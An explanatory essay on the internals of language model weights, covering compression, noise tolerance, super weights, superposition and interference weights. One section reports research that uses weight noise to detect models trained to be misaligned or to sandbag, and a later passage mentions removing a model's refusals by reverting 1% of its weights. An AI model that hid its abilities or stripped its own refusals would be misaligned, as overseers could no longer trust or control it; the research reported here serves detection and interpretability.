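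### Can large models be greatly compressed?

Rounding weights from 16 bits to four shrinks a model to about a quarter of its size, but some people expect far greater reductions. In an online discussion in July 2026, one participant argued that adding weights mainly gives training a larger space in which to find a simple solution. If so, the final solution could be small even in a huge network.

The argument relied on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the hypothesis that a large network contains a much smaller one that can match its performance. In the original 2018 method, researchers train a network, delete its smallest weights, return the others to their starting values and train again, and they repeat this several times. The participant acknowledged that the search takes too much computation to be useful for large models.

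An opponent replied that, if this were right, trained models should be massively compressible, and larger ones even more so. The opponent thought that well-trained language models have some unused weights, but far fewer than this would imply. The opponent argued that once a network has found a good general method using some of its weights, it will use the rest to learn another, because there is always more to predict in internet text. It can at least use spare weights to memorise.

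The first participant cited two papers as evidence that larger networks are indeed more compressible. One reports that the effective dimension of image networks falls as they grow. Effective dimension counts the directions in which the loss curves noticeably, usually with the formula

Σ λ/(λ + z)

where the λ's are the curvatures and z is a cut-off. A steep direction counts as almost 1 and a flat one as almost 0. The opponent objected that the paper had calculated only about 100 curvatures for networks with 100,000 to 1.6 million weights. Since no direction can count as more than 1, the result could never exceed 100. The paper maintains that the remaining directions contribute very little, which is true only if the cut-off is high enough.

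The other paper bases its result on language models trained with a special method to make them compressible. The opponent pointed out that these models predicted text much worse than ordinary ones and that their sample outputs looked incoherent. The opponent also attributed most reports of extreme compressibility to models that hadn't been trained enough to use their capacity, or to lax standards for judging whether compression had harmed a model.

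A simple solution might be spread across the whole network, in which case deleting individual weights would destroy it. But researchers have also tried removing directions with low curvature. When Merullo and colleagues did this to OLMo-2, it damaged arithmetic and factual recall.

The rounding experiments mostly support the opponent. Rounding each weight to four bits preserves most of a model's abilities, but rounding to three often doesn't, at least in models with under ten billion weights. This saves far less space than a small hidden solution would allow. The results also fit the objection about lax standards, since common-sense tests and loss measurements missed damage that showed up in hard math problems and counts of stored facts.

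Larger models do tolerate rounding better, which gives some support to the other side. Qwen3-30B lost almost nothing at three bits with GPTQ, and Kumar and colleagues found less damage in larger models trained on the same amount of data. But those larger models had seen fewer tokens per weight, so they may have been further from using their full capacity. None of these experiments rules out a much smaller network with the same abilities, because they test only whether simple changes to the finished weights can produce one.

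## Random noise and the deletion of single weights

Besides rounding weights, researchers have tested models by adding random noise to the weights and by deleting single weights. Some large language models answer maths questions about as well after noise has changed all of their billions of weights as they did before. But setting one particular weight to zero can leave a model unable to write a sentence.

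### Why networks should fail gradually

The idea that neural networks tolerate damage is much older than language models. In the 1980s, connectionists argued that the mind works like a network of many simple units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted local codes, the most obvious design, with distributed ones. In *Imperfect patterns*, Coyne (2023) quotes the same three researchers' claim that their model's recall "degrades gracefully" when the input is poor or the network is damaged. He explains that damage to one part makes the whole network a little worse but doesn't erase any particular memory, whereas a bug can stop an ordinary program completely.

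Averaging explains why this should happen. If a unit adds up 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1 with a weight of 0.01, the total is 100. Deleting 100 of the weights lowers the total to 99. Adding random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the weights themselves, does about as little harm, because the errors mostly cancel out and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If the same total came from only 100 inputs with weights of 1, noise as large as the weights would typically shift it by 10.

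The calculation assumes that no single input matters much more than the others. If one of the 10,000 inputs were 5,000 instead of 1, the total would be about 150, and deleting that input's weight would remove a third of it.

### Adding noise to every weight

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested how trained language models tolerate noise in their weights. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They made 500 noisy copies of each model and tested them on GSM8K and on Countdown, a task that requires combining given numbers to reach a target.

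None of the copies of the smallest model matched or beat the original on GSM8K, and 8% did on Countdown. For the largest model, 64% of the copies did on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown. The share of copies that improved by at least five points also grew with model size.

If the noise flipped a few answers at random, as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong, at least half of the copies would match or beat the original, so the 64% figure mainly shows that the noise did the large model little harm overall. Some copies can be shown to be really better only if they also beat the original on questions that were not used to choose them.

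Gan and Isola tested this too. They made thousands of noisy copies, scored each on 200 training questions, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to new questions by vote. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 76.4% for the model with 1.5 billion weights and from 79.8% to 87.1% for the one with 3 billion. These results were competitive with those of standard training methods using the same amount of computation.

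Some of the gain comes from the voting, which also helped models that Gan and Isola had trained in other ways. The single best copy also beat the original, but by less. Another part of the gain comes from formatting, which accounts for about three-fifths of the 3-billion-weight model's newly correct answers. The original had already solved these questions, 19.0% of the test, but the automatic checker rejected the form of its answers. The other newly correct answers, on 12.3% of the test questions, were to questions the original had got wrong.

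The method needs a model that has already learned a lot. On Countdown it didn't help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, and untrained models stayed near zero whatever their size.

### Why the best copies are specialists

A copy that did well on one task often did badly on others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. They measured disagreement between the rankings as 1 minus their average correlation, which is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Disagreement rose with model size, and some groups of copies were good at mathematics but poor at chemistry.

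Training on many tasks at once could produce this pattern. Suppose a model has one weight, x, and its loss is (x − 1)² on task A and (x + 1)² on task B. The average loss is lowest at x = 0, where the loss on each task is 1. Moving x to 0.1 lowers the loss on A to 0.81 and raises the loss on B to 1.21. The average rises by only 0.01, so the model looks almost unchanged on the training mixture. A random step is equally likely to help either task.

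Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. They trained it on straight lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to its weights. The noisy copies continued a test line in many different ways, and a few fitted it much better than the original did. When they trained the network on straight lines alone, its predictions were already almost perfect and noise couldn't improve them. In an untrained network, noise hardly changed the shape of the predictions.

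Gan and Isola leave open whether the same cause is at work in language models. Chance could explain some of the rise in their measure of specialisation as models get larger. If noise hardly affects a large model's abilities, the differences between its copies' scores will be partly luck, and lucky scores on different tasks are unrelated.

### Deleting one weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a single weight in Meta's Llama-7B that ruins the model when set to zero, and they call it a super weight.

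They found it by running a single prompt through the model and recording the largest inputs and outputs of the MLP output matrix in each layer. In layer 2, input 7,003 and output 3,968 were both far larger than the rest, so the weight connecting them was the likely cause. They then removed that weight and repeated the search until no such spikes were left. Most of the models they examined have at most three super weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six.

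The table shows the results for Llama-7B. Average accuracy covers seven tests, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The last row is explained below.

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy | LAMBADA | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
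| Super weight deleted, large activation restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

Six of the tests are multiple-choice, so guessing would give an average of about 29%, and the damaged model did only slightly better. The rise in perplexity corresponds to about 5.4 nats per token. Deleting 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, added only 0.07 nats.

Setting the super weight to zero also makes the model's text incoherent. Wesel (2025), in *language models are getting harder to kill*, gave Llama-7B an unfinished sentence about a favourite condiment. The intact model completed it with mustard. With the super weight at zero, the model produced a short string of punctuation with Greek and Chinese characters.

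Yu and colleagues measured how removing the super weight changes the model's predictions. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, the probabilities of "the", a full stop and a comma rose about twofold, fivefold and tenfold, respectively.

### One very large activation

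The damage starts with a single activation. In layer 2, the MLP module produces one unusually large hidden value. The super weight multiplies this value and writes the result to one position in the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so the result stays almost the same size. Deleting the super weight shrinks this activation by 75%.

Sun, Chen and colleagues had already described such activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Some were 100,000 times larger than others. Their values hardly depend on the input, so they act as constants that the model needs, and they draw the attention of later layers to the tokens where they occur.

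To find out how much of the damage comes from losing this activation, Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight and restored the activation to its original value. This recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy but reversed only about a tenth of the increase in loss on Wikipedia text, so most of the damage to prediction must come from the weight's other effects. The weight acts on every token, while the restored activation belongs to only one. The accuracy figure may be too high. On two of the seven tests, the restored model's listed score matches the original's to two decimal places, which would be unlikely for a model this badly damaged.

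Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity rose enormously in all five. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of four-choice school science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because the model can still rank given answers fairly well when it can no longer write coherent text.

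They also deleted the two largest weights of this kind in each of five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, with no effect. They conclude that the super weight effect isn't universal, but the experiment doesn't quite show this, because they picked the weights by size and didn't search for activation spikes. It shows instead that size is a poor guide to which weights matter. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet deleting them was harmless.

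Like a small singular value, a weight of ordinary size can matter a lot if the activation it multiplies is very large. An input 1,000 times larger than usual raises the curvature along the weight about a millionfold, which is why searching for activation spikes finds these weights. Subramanian and colleagues tried 1,000 text samples on OLMo-1B, and nine positions produced the largest spikes in all of them, so the choice of prompt matters little.

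Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many separate modules called experts, have a similar weakness. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing a very small number of experts greatly reduces output quality, especially in mathematical reasoning. Researchers don't know how training gives a few parts so much influence. Apple, where much of the super weight research took place, lists this as a question for future work.

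### Random steps and chosen steps

The two experiments are consistent because a random change and a chosen one point in very different directions. If a model's million weights are changed by a random step of length 1, the squares of the step's components along a million perpendicular directions add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each square is one millionth on average. The step therefore typically extends only about a thousandth of its length along any particular direction.

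Suppose a step of length x along one direction raises the loss by 5x² nats, and steps along the other directions don't change it. A step of length 1 in that one direction adds 5 nats, roughly as much as deleting the super weight did in Llama-7B. A random step of the same length adds 0.000005 nats on average.

The noise that Gan and Isola added was a much longer step than the deletion of one weight. In a model with 32 billion weights, it has a length of about

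0.005 × √32,000,000,000 ≈ 894

while deleting a weight of 0.5 is a step of length 0.5. But the noise typically moves that weight by only about 0.005, or 1% of its value. A model can therefore survive a step more than a thousand times as long, provided that hardly any of it falls on the sensitive weight.

Random noise can be harmful, because the expected increase in loss depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions, as it does for rounding errors. A noise test therefore measures the weights' average sensitivity, and a model that passes it may still fail when one particular weight is deleted.

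Subramanian and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained only a few weights and kept the rest fixed. OLMo-1B initially answered 60.7% of the science questions correctly. Training 4,096 positions they had classed as super weights lowered accuracy to 26.3%, about chance. Training the same number of random positions in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64.2%. They ran the random version only once, but the gap is very large.

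### Longer training and sensitivity to noise

A model's tolerance of noise also depends on how long it has trained. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained models with 30 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of their random starting values. For any given amount of noise, perplexity rose more in models that had trained longer.

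Longer training also improved the models' performance before noise was added, so more training makes the noisy model worse only past a certain point, as in the formula that Kumar and colleagues fitted for rounding. This point comes earlier when there is more noise.

Springer and colleagues explain this with a simple linear network, two d × d matrices multiplied together, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time from strongest to weakest. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the error by σ². But the weights that store the pattern also multiply the noise, and with noise of standard deviation γ this adds 2dγ²σ. The error after noise therefore changes by

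(2dγ² − σ) × σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 2. Learning a pattern of strength 5 removes 25 from the error and adds 10 through the noise, so it is still worthwhile. Learning a pattern of strength 1 removes 1 and adds 2, so the noisy network would have a lower error without it. On this account, the patterns a network learns late in training are real, but noise can make them increase the error.

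Fine-tuning can have the same effect as noise. After training to follow instructions, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues did not find this drop in 7-billion-weight models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. A larger model may need more text before it reaches the turning point. This could also help explain why the large Qwen models tolerated noise so well, if they were trained on fewer tokens per weight than the small ones.

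The amount of training may not be the only cause. In the experiments on rounding, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the damage depended strongly on how the learning rate fell during training. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually to zero in all their small models. This makes the models comparable, but it leaves open whether a different schedule would have kept the longer-trained ones as robust as the rest.

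### Testing for misalignment with noise

A model's sensitivity to noise in its weights might reveal something about what it has learned. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tested whether this sensitivity could expose models that pursue goals their developers don't want. The group suspected that a model strategising deeply might rely on more fragile computations, so small changes to its weights would alter its behaviour more.

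Local volume estimates the probability that randomly chosen weights would produce a network with similar behaviour. To calculate it, researchers pick random directions in weight space and move along each until the model's output probabilities have changed by a set amount. If short steps are enough, the volume is small and the model is sensitive to changes in its weights.

The researchers tried this on POSER, a collection of models, some deliberately trained to be misaligned. An earlier method, which adds noise to the activations instead of the weights, works well there because strong noise changes the misaligned models more than the aligned ones. The researchers expected the same pattern with noise in the weights, but the misaligned models changed slightly less than the others on average. The difference was too small to separate the two kinds reliably. Restricting the noise to the layer that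 the activation method used didn't help.

EleutherAI also used local volume to look for inputs on which a model behaves abnormally. It scored each method by the probability that an abnormal input ranks above a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. Treating inputs with a small volume as abnormal scored 0.380. A more elaborate version, which compared the step lengths in a fixed set of directions with those for normal inputs, scored 0.572. The best method that used activations scored 0.762.

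The group has no plans to continue this research and now studies how changes in the training data affect a model. Its reason is that weights are "inherently meaningless and uninterpretable". The experiments don't support such a broad claim. They averaged over random directions, and a bad goal that depended on a few particular directions would barely affect that average. In the network that adds modulo 113, researchers worked out what the weights do by looking for a specific pattern in them.

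Noise may be better at uncovering abilities that a model has been trained to hide. Tice and colleagues used it on models that deliberately underperform. Gan and Isola cite that work and consider whether hidden abilities could explain their own results. They think not, because noise also improved the base version of OLMo-3, whose training data and methods are public and show no sign of training to hide abilities.

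## Features that share dimensions, and the interference weights this creates

Weights are hard to read when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition). Superposition also creates connections between unrelated features. Some of these connections make a network's predictions worse, and researchers can now identify individual ones in a trained language model and measure the harm.

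### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer has two units and has to store three features. We can give each feature its own direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores the features that are present as the sum of their directions. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

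| Features present | Activations | Read-outs | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each read-out also picks up −0.5 of every other feature present, and this unwanted contribution is called interference. When only one feature is present, interference does no harm because the cut-off removes it. With two features, the network still identifies the right ones but at half strength, and with all three it detects nothing.

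The layout therefore suits rare features. If each of the three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.03% of inputs, compared with half of inputs if each is present half the time.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition by overlapping directions that a decoder can still read, rather than by units that respond to several features, since units can do that without superposition. In the distributed code for "cat" and "night" described earlier, both units responded to both features, but the features' directions were at right angles, so the network could recover each feature exactly.

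### When training produces superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such layouts by themselves. Their networks compress a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and then try to rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b holds a constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the artificial training data, each feature has the value 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1.

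In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of different importance. When all the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the cut-off never stored more features than they had dimensions.

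In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each read-out picks up +0.31 of each neighbour's value. Because this interference is positive, a cut-off at zero doesn't remove it. The networks learned negative constants b that push it below zero, but these also shrink or remove weak genuine signals.

Elhage and colleagues also calculated what share of a dimension each feature gets. For directions of length 1, this share is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. Each feature in the triangle gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three shares add up to the two available dimensions. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/2, and one in a pentagon gets 2/5.

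The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only 1/64, or about 0.016. Elhage and colleagues suspect that real networks are "noisily simulating" much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit, but they say it is very unclear how far their results from toy models carry over to real networks.

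According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference between overlapping features behaves like unstructured noise when the features are rare and mostly unrelated, but it can strengthen the signal when they tend to occur together. If "beach" and "sea" have similar directions, for example, the presence of one raises the read-out of the other, which is often present too.

### Recovering the features

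Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy models themselves. The features of a language model are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from its activations, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. It first calculates a strength for each direction and then rebuilds the activations:

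z = f(Ax + c), x̂ = Dz + d

Here f is a cut-off that sets most of the strengths z to zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training lowers

(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The second term matters because the same activations can be written in many ways. In the triangle, (1, 0) is the first direction alone, but it is also twice the first direction plus the second and the third, because the three directions add up to zero. The strengths total 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so training favours the first description.

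A transcoder has the same design but predicts an MLP module's output from its input, so that its features can stand in for the hidden units. Each feature has one list of weights for what activates it and another for what it adds to the residual stream, so researchers can follow a calculation through the module.

To judge the features, researchers usually ask a language model to describe each one from passages where it is active. They then measure how well the description predicts where else the feature is active.

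### Similar scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on anything a network has learned. They replaced all the weights in Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as each original matrix. They trained sparse autoencoders on both versions and had Llama-3.1-70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder. The same model then used the descriptions to judge whether the words marked in a text were the right ones.

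In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest model, the random version scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, and the scores fell close to chance.

The control suggests that the readable features of a random network come from individual input tokens. Random weights scramble the same token in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for the word "dog", and the description "the word dog" will predict very well when that feature activates. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, features covered more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. *Quantifying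 Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the features of Pythia-70M with those of a randomised copy and found little similarity.

A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. But the experiment doesn't show that autoencoders miss what networks learn, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does. The random models also predicted text very badly, even though each of their weight matrices had the same average and spread as its trained counterpart.

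In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but held some parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well at editing facts.

The most successful restriction still let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which is enough to reach an overlap of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in this space overlap by only about 0.02.

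Korznikov and colleagues got a more worrying result when they tested autoencoders on artificial activations, whose features were known. They generated the activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%.

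The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B, changing only those starting weights. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. They regard the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

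### Virtual weights

Once researchers have a list of features, they can calculate how strongly each one acts on the others. If feature A adds one direction to the residual stream and feature B reads along another, the overlap between the two directions is the direct effect of A on B. This effect is a virtual weight, which the model doesn't store but researchers can compute by multiplying the matrices between the two features.

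In the triangle, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW:

| | Read-out 1 | Read-out 2 | Read-out 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The network's task is to pass on each feature unchanged, so only the three 1s are useful. The six values of −0.5 are interference weights, which exist because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another.

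Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider two definitions of interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. The first defines interference as the difference between a network's virtual weights and those of an ideal network that has room for every feature. The second defines a virtual weight as interference if removing only that weight doesn't raise the loss.

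Both definitions cover the same six weights in the triangle. For example, removing the −0.5 weight from feature 1 to read-out 2 changes nothing when only feature 1 is present. When features 1 and 2 are both present, removing it raises read-out 2 from 0.5 to the correct value of 1.

Olah and colleagues trained a network to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, then trained it again from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Interference weights therefore resemble noise in that they depend on the random start. With longer training, they became more regular but still didn't match between the two networks.

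The useful weights in this network were also larger than most of the others, so they were easy to recognise. In a more complicated network, where 128 features sharing 16 dimensions acted on one another, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size. Discarding small weights would therefore remove some useful ones and keep some interference.

Interference weights still affect what a network does, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues think it is probably safe to ignore interference weights when studying whether a model's goals are dangerous, but they aren't fully convinced. They ask readers to have low confidence in all the claims in their note.

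### A small model with 331 million virtual weights

The toy networks had known features and artificial data. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on English text and computer code. The transformer has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream with 256 dimensions and about 2.9 million weights. It leaves out the rescaling steps that most transformers use, so multiplying the matrices along each path gives a fixed table of virtual weights.

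A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the hidden units of the MLP module. A correction term makes up for the transcoder's errors, so the expanded model gives the same outputs as the original. The input consists of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 text positions, for a total of 5,120 items. Attention has four heads, each with its own virtual weights.

| From | To | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Scores for the next token | 21.0 million |
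| Tokens and positions | Transcoder features | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder features | Scores for the next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions, through attention | Scores for the next token | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions, through attention | Transcoder features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | Attention between them | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights in total, more than 100 times the number of weights in the original model. Training can't set them all separately. For example, the 16.8 million that connect one token directly to the score of another come from two tables with about a million numbers each. Changing a token's vector to correct one of its virtual weights also changes many of the others.

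### A connection that only does harm

The training text includes some titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, correctly predicting "E" after "IN". However, the largest virtual weight from "IN" to a next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

The model gets the right answer, "E", because several paths contribute to each score. The direct path from the current token and its position supports "Mrs" most, the attention path supports "ely" most, and the MLP path supports "ATION" most. Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three. Someone reading the largest weights one at a time would learn very little about this prediction.

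Turner and colleagues use two measures to decide which virtual weights matter. Effectiveness estimates how far a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var_p(a)

Here a is the list of the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and Var_p is their variance, weighted by the model's probabilities p. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula comes from the Fisher information, and the method descends from the deletion rule in *Optimal Brain Damage*.

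For a weight w that affects the score of a single token j, the formula becomes

½ × w² × average of s² × p_j × (1 − p_j)

where s is the activation at the weight's source. Suppose that w is 1 and that the source is active, with s = 1, for one token in 100. If the model then gives token j a probability of 30%, the effectiveness is about 0.001 nats. If the probability is 0.01%, it is about 0.0000005 nats, some 2,000 times lower. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other paths make its target very unlikely.

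Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when a weight is removed. For a weight that affects one score, it is the average of

ln(1 − p_j × (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, if j is the token that comes next

ln(1 − p_j × (1 − e^(−sw))), if it isn't

The logarithm is negative for a positive weight, because removing the weight leaves more probability for the other tokens. A positive weight therefore helps only if its target comes next often enough. The token "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the predictions worse.

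The harm is small because the weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, and "T" came first and "E" second. The others near the top were also plausible continuations in capital letters.

The virtual weights from "IN" roughly follow a bell curve, but their effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, and the median effectiveness is about 10,000 times lower than the highest. A histogram of the weights would therefore make most of them look more similar in importance than they are.

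### When large weights mislead

Large virtual weights aren't always interference. The largest weights of a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text connect it to the Chinese full stop and fragments of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. A feature for the endings of French and other European words has its largest weights to pieces of Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Ranking this feature's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remain near the top.

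Another feature is active at line breaks in lists of declarations in code. A token's position in the text has little net effect on this feature, even though the feature's largest positive weights come from positions. Positions also act on it through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The line-break token itself has only a weak positive weight, and the strongest negative weights come from other kinds of blank space.

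Turner and colleagues used the effectiveness scores to find a better explanation. Attention activates the feature when the surrounding text looks like code, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to whitespace other than line breaks. The feature's function depends more on what suppresses it than on what activates it, which is easy to miss if you read only the largest positive weights.

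Across the whole model, the most effective weights are nearly all helpful. Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights, chosen to include many very effective ones. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

### How many virtual weights can be removed

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

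| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss, nats per token |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest virtual weights first did much more damage. Even with the effectiveness ranking, the model performed much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights remained, which is about as many weights as the original model has.

Each stored weight contributes to many virtual weights, so deleting a single virtual weight has no equivalent in the original matrices. Deleting 70% of the virtual weights therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the model's 2.9 million stored weights are unnecessary. The remaining 30% of virtual weights still number about 99 million, or 34 for every stored weight.

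They also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen virtual weights, using a billion tokens of text. Of these weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but tens of per cent of the weights were clearly helpful. Keeping every helpful weight would therefore leave tens of millions to read.

Most of these weights help very little. The most helpful 2.43% of the sample account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. Keeping 2.43% would leave about eight million weights, which seems more manageable.

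But the missing 10% would probably matter. If we scale the sample up to all the virtual weights and assume that their effects add up, losing that 10% would raise the loss by about 0.6 nats per token. The same calculation gives 0.06 nats for the last 1%, close to the measured increase in loss when only 15% of the weights are kept. These estimates are rough, because a few very helpful weights dominate the sample and removing many weights together can have a different effect from removing each alone.

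### Why removing interference isn't enough

Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary but not sufficient for reading a whole model from its weights. They doubt that a better way of scoring the weights would make much difference, because helpfulness already measures the effect on the loss directly and still leaves so many weights. They suspect the problem is the basis, the set of units they calculate the weights between.

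Suppose 2,000 tokens usually end a word and 2,000 others usually begin one. Expressing the rule that a new word can follow a finished one then takes 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million virtual weights between tokens. All of them may be helpful, so no filter should remove them. If the basis had one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", a single weight could express the same rule. In a better basis, most weights would be ineffective or harmful, leaving only a small set to read.

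Some transcoder features in this study respond to several unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably do too. But this can't explain the weight from "IN" to "utions", because both are tokens and the path between them doesn't involve the transcoder. The evidence for interference therefore doesn't depend on the disputed methods for finding features.

Another scoring method might do much better, because helpfulness tests one weight at a time. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a ranking by removing many parts of a network together. At each training step, the method picks a random number of parts to keep and adjusts the ranking to lower the loss of the remaining network. It took first place on a public benchmark for finding which parts of a language model produce its answers on particular tasks. However, the benchmark covers attention heads,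 MLP modules and the connections between them, not virtual weights between features.

Arora and colleagues also used the method on the stored weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Returning 1% of these weights to their values before fine-tuning removed the model's refusals while preserving its other abilities. But refusal is a single behaviour, and reading a whole model would require a ranking that works for everything the model does.

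Calculating effectiveness and helpfulness for every virtual weight in a large model also takes too much compute. Other researchers try to avoid the problem by splitting the stored weights into components, or by training models in which nearly all weights are zero, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

### Randomness that training can't remove

Superposition can also make the stored weights look random. In 2026, a researcher trained small networks to remove noise from lists in which two or three entries were 1 and the rest were 0. One network had more hidden units than inputs, so it didn't need superposition. Another had 3,072 inputs but only 1,024 hidden units. The two networks had the same number of weights and trained on practically unlimited data.

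In the network without superposition, the weights into the hidden units took only five values. In the network with superposition, they formed a few clusters, but the values within each cluster looked random. Limited data couldn't have caused this apparent randomness, and the task treats all inputs alike.

The researcher explains the result with frustration, a concept from physics. An example is three magnets at the corners of a triangle, each able to point up or down, where every pair has lower energy when its magnets point in opposite directions. Two magnets can do this, but the third will always match one of them. In a large triangular grid, a huge number of irregular arrangements have equally low energy, and all of them contain some neighboring magnets that point the same way.

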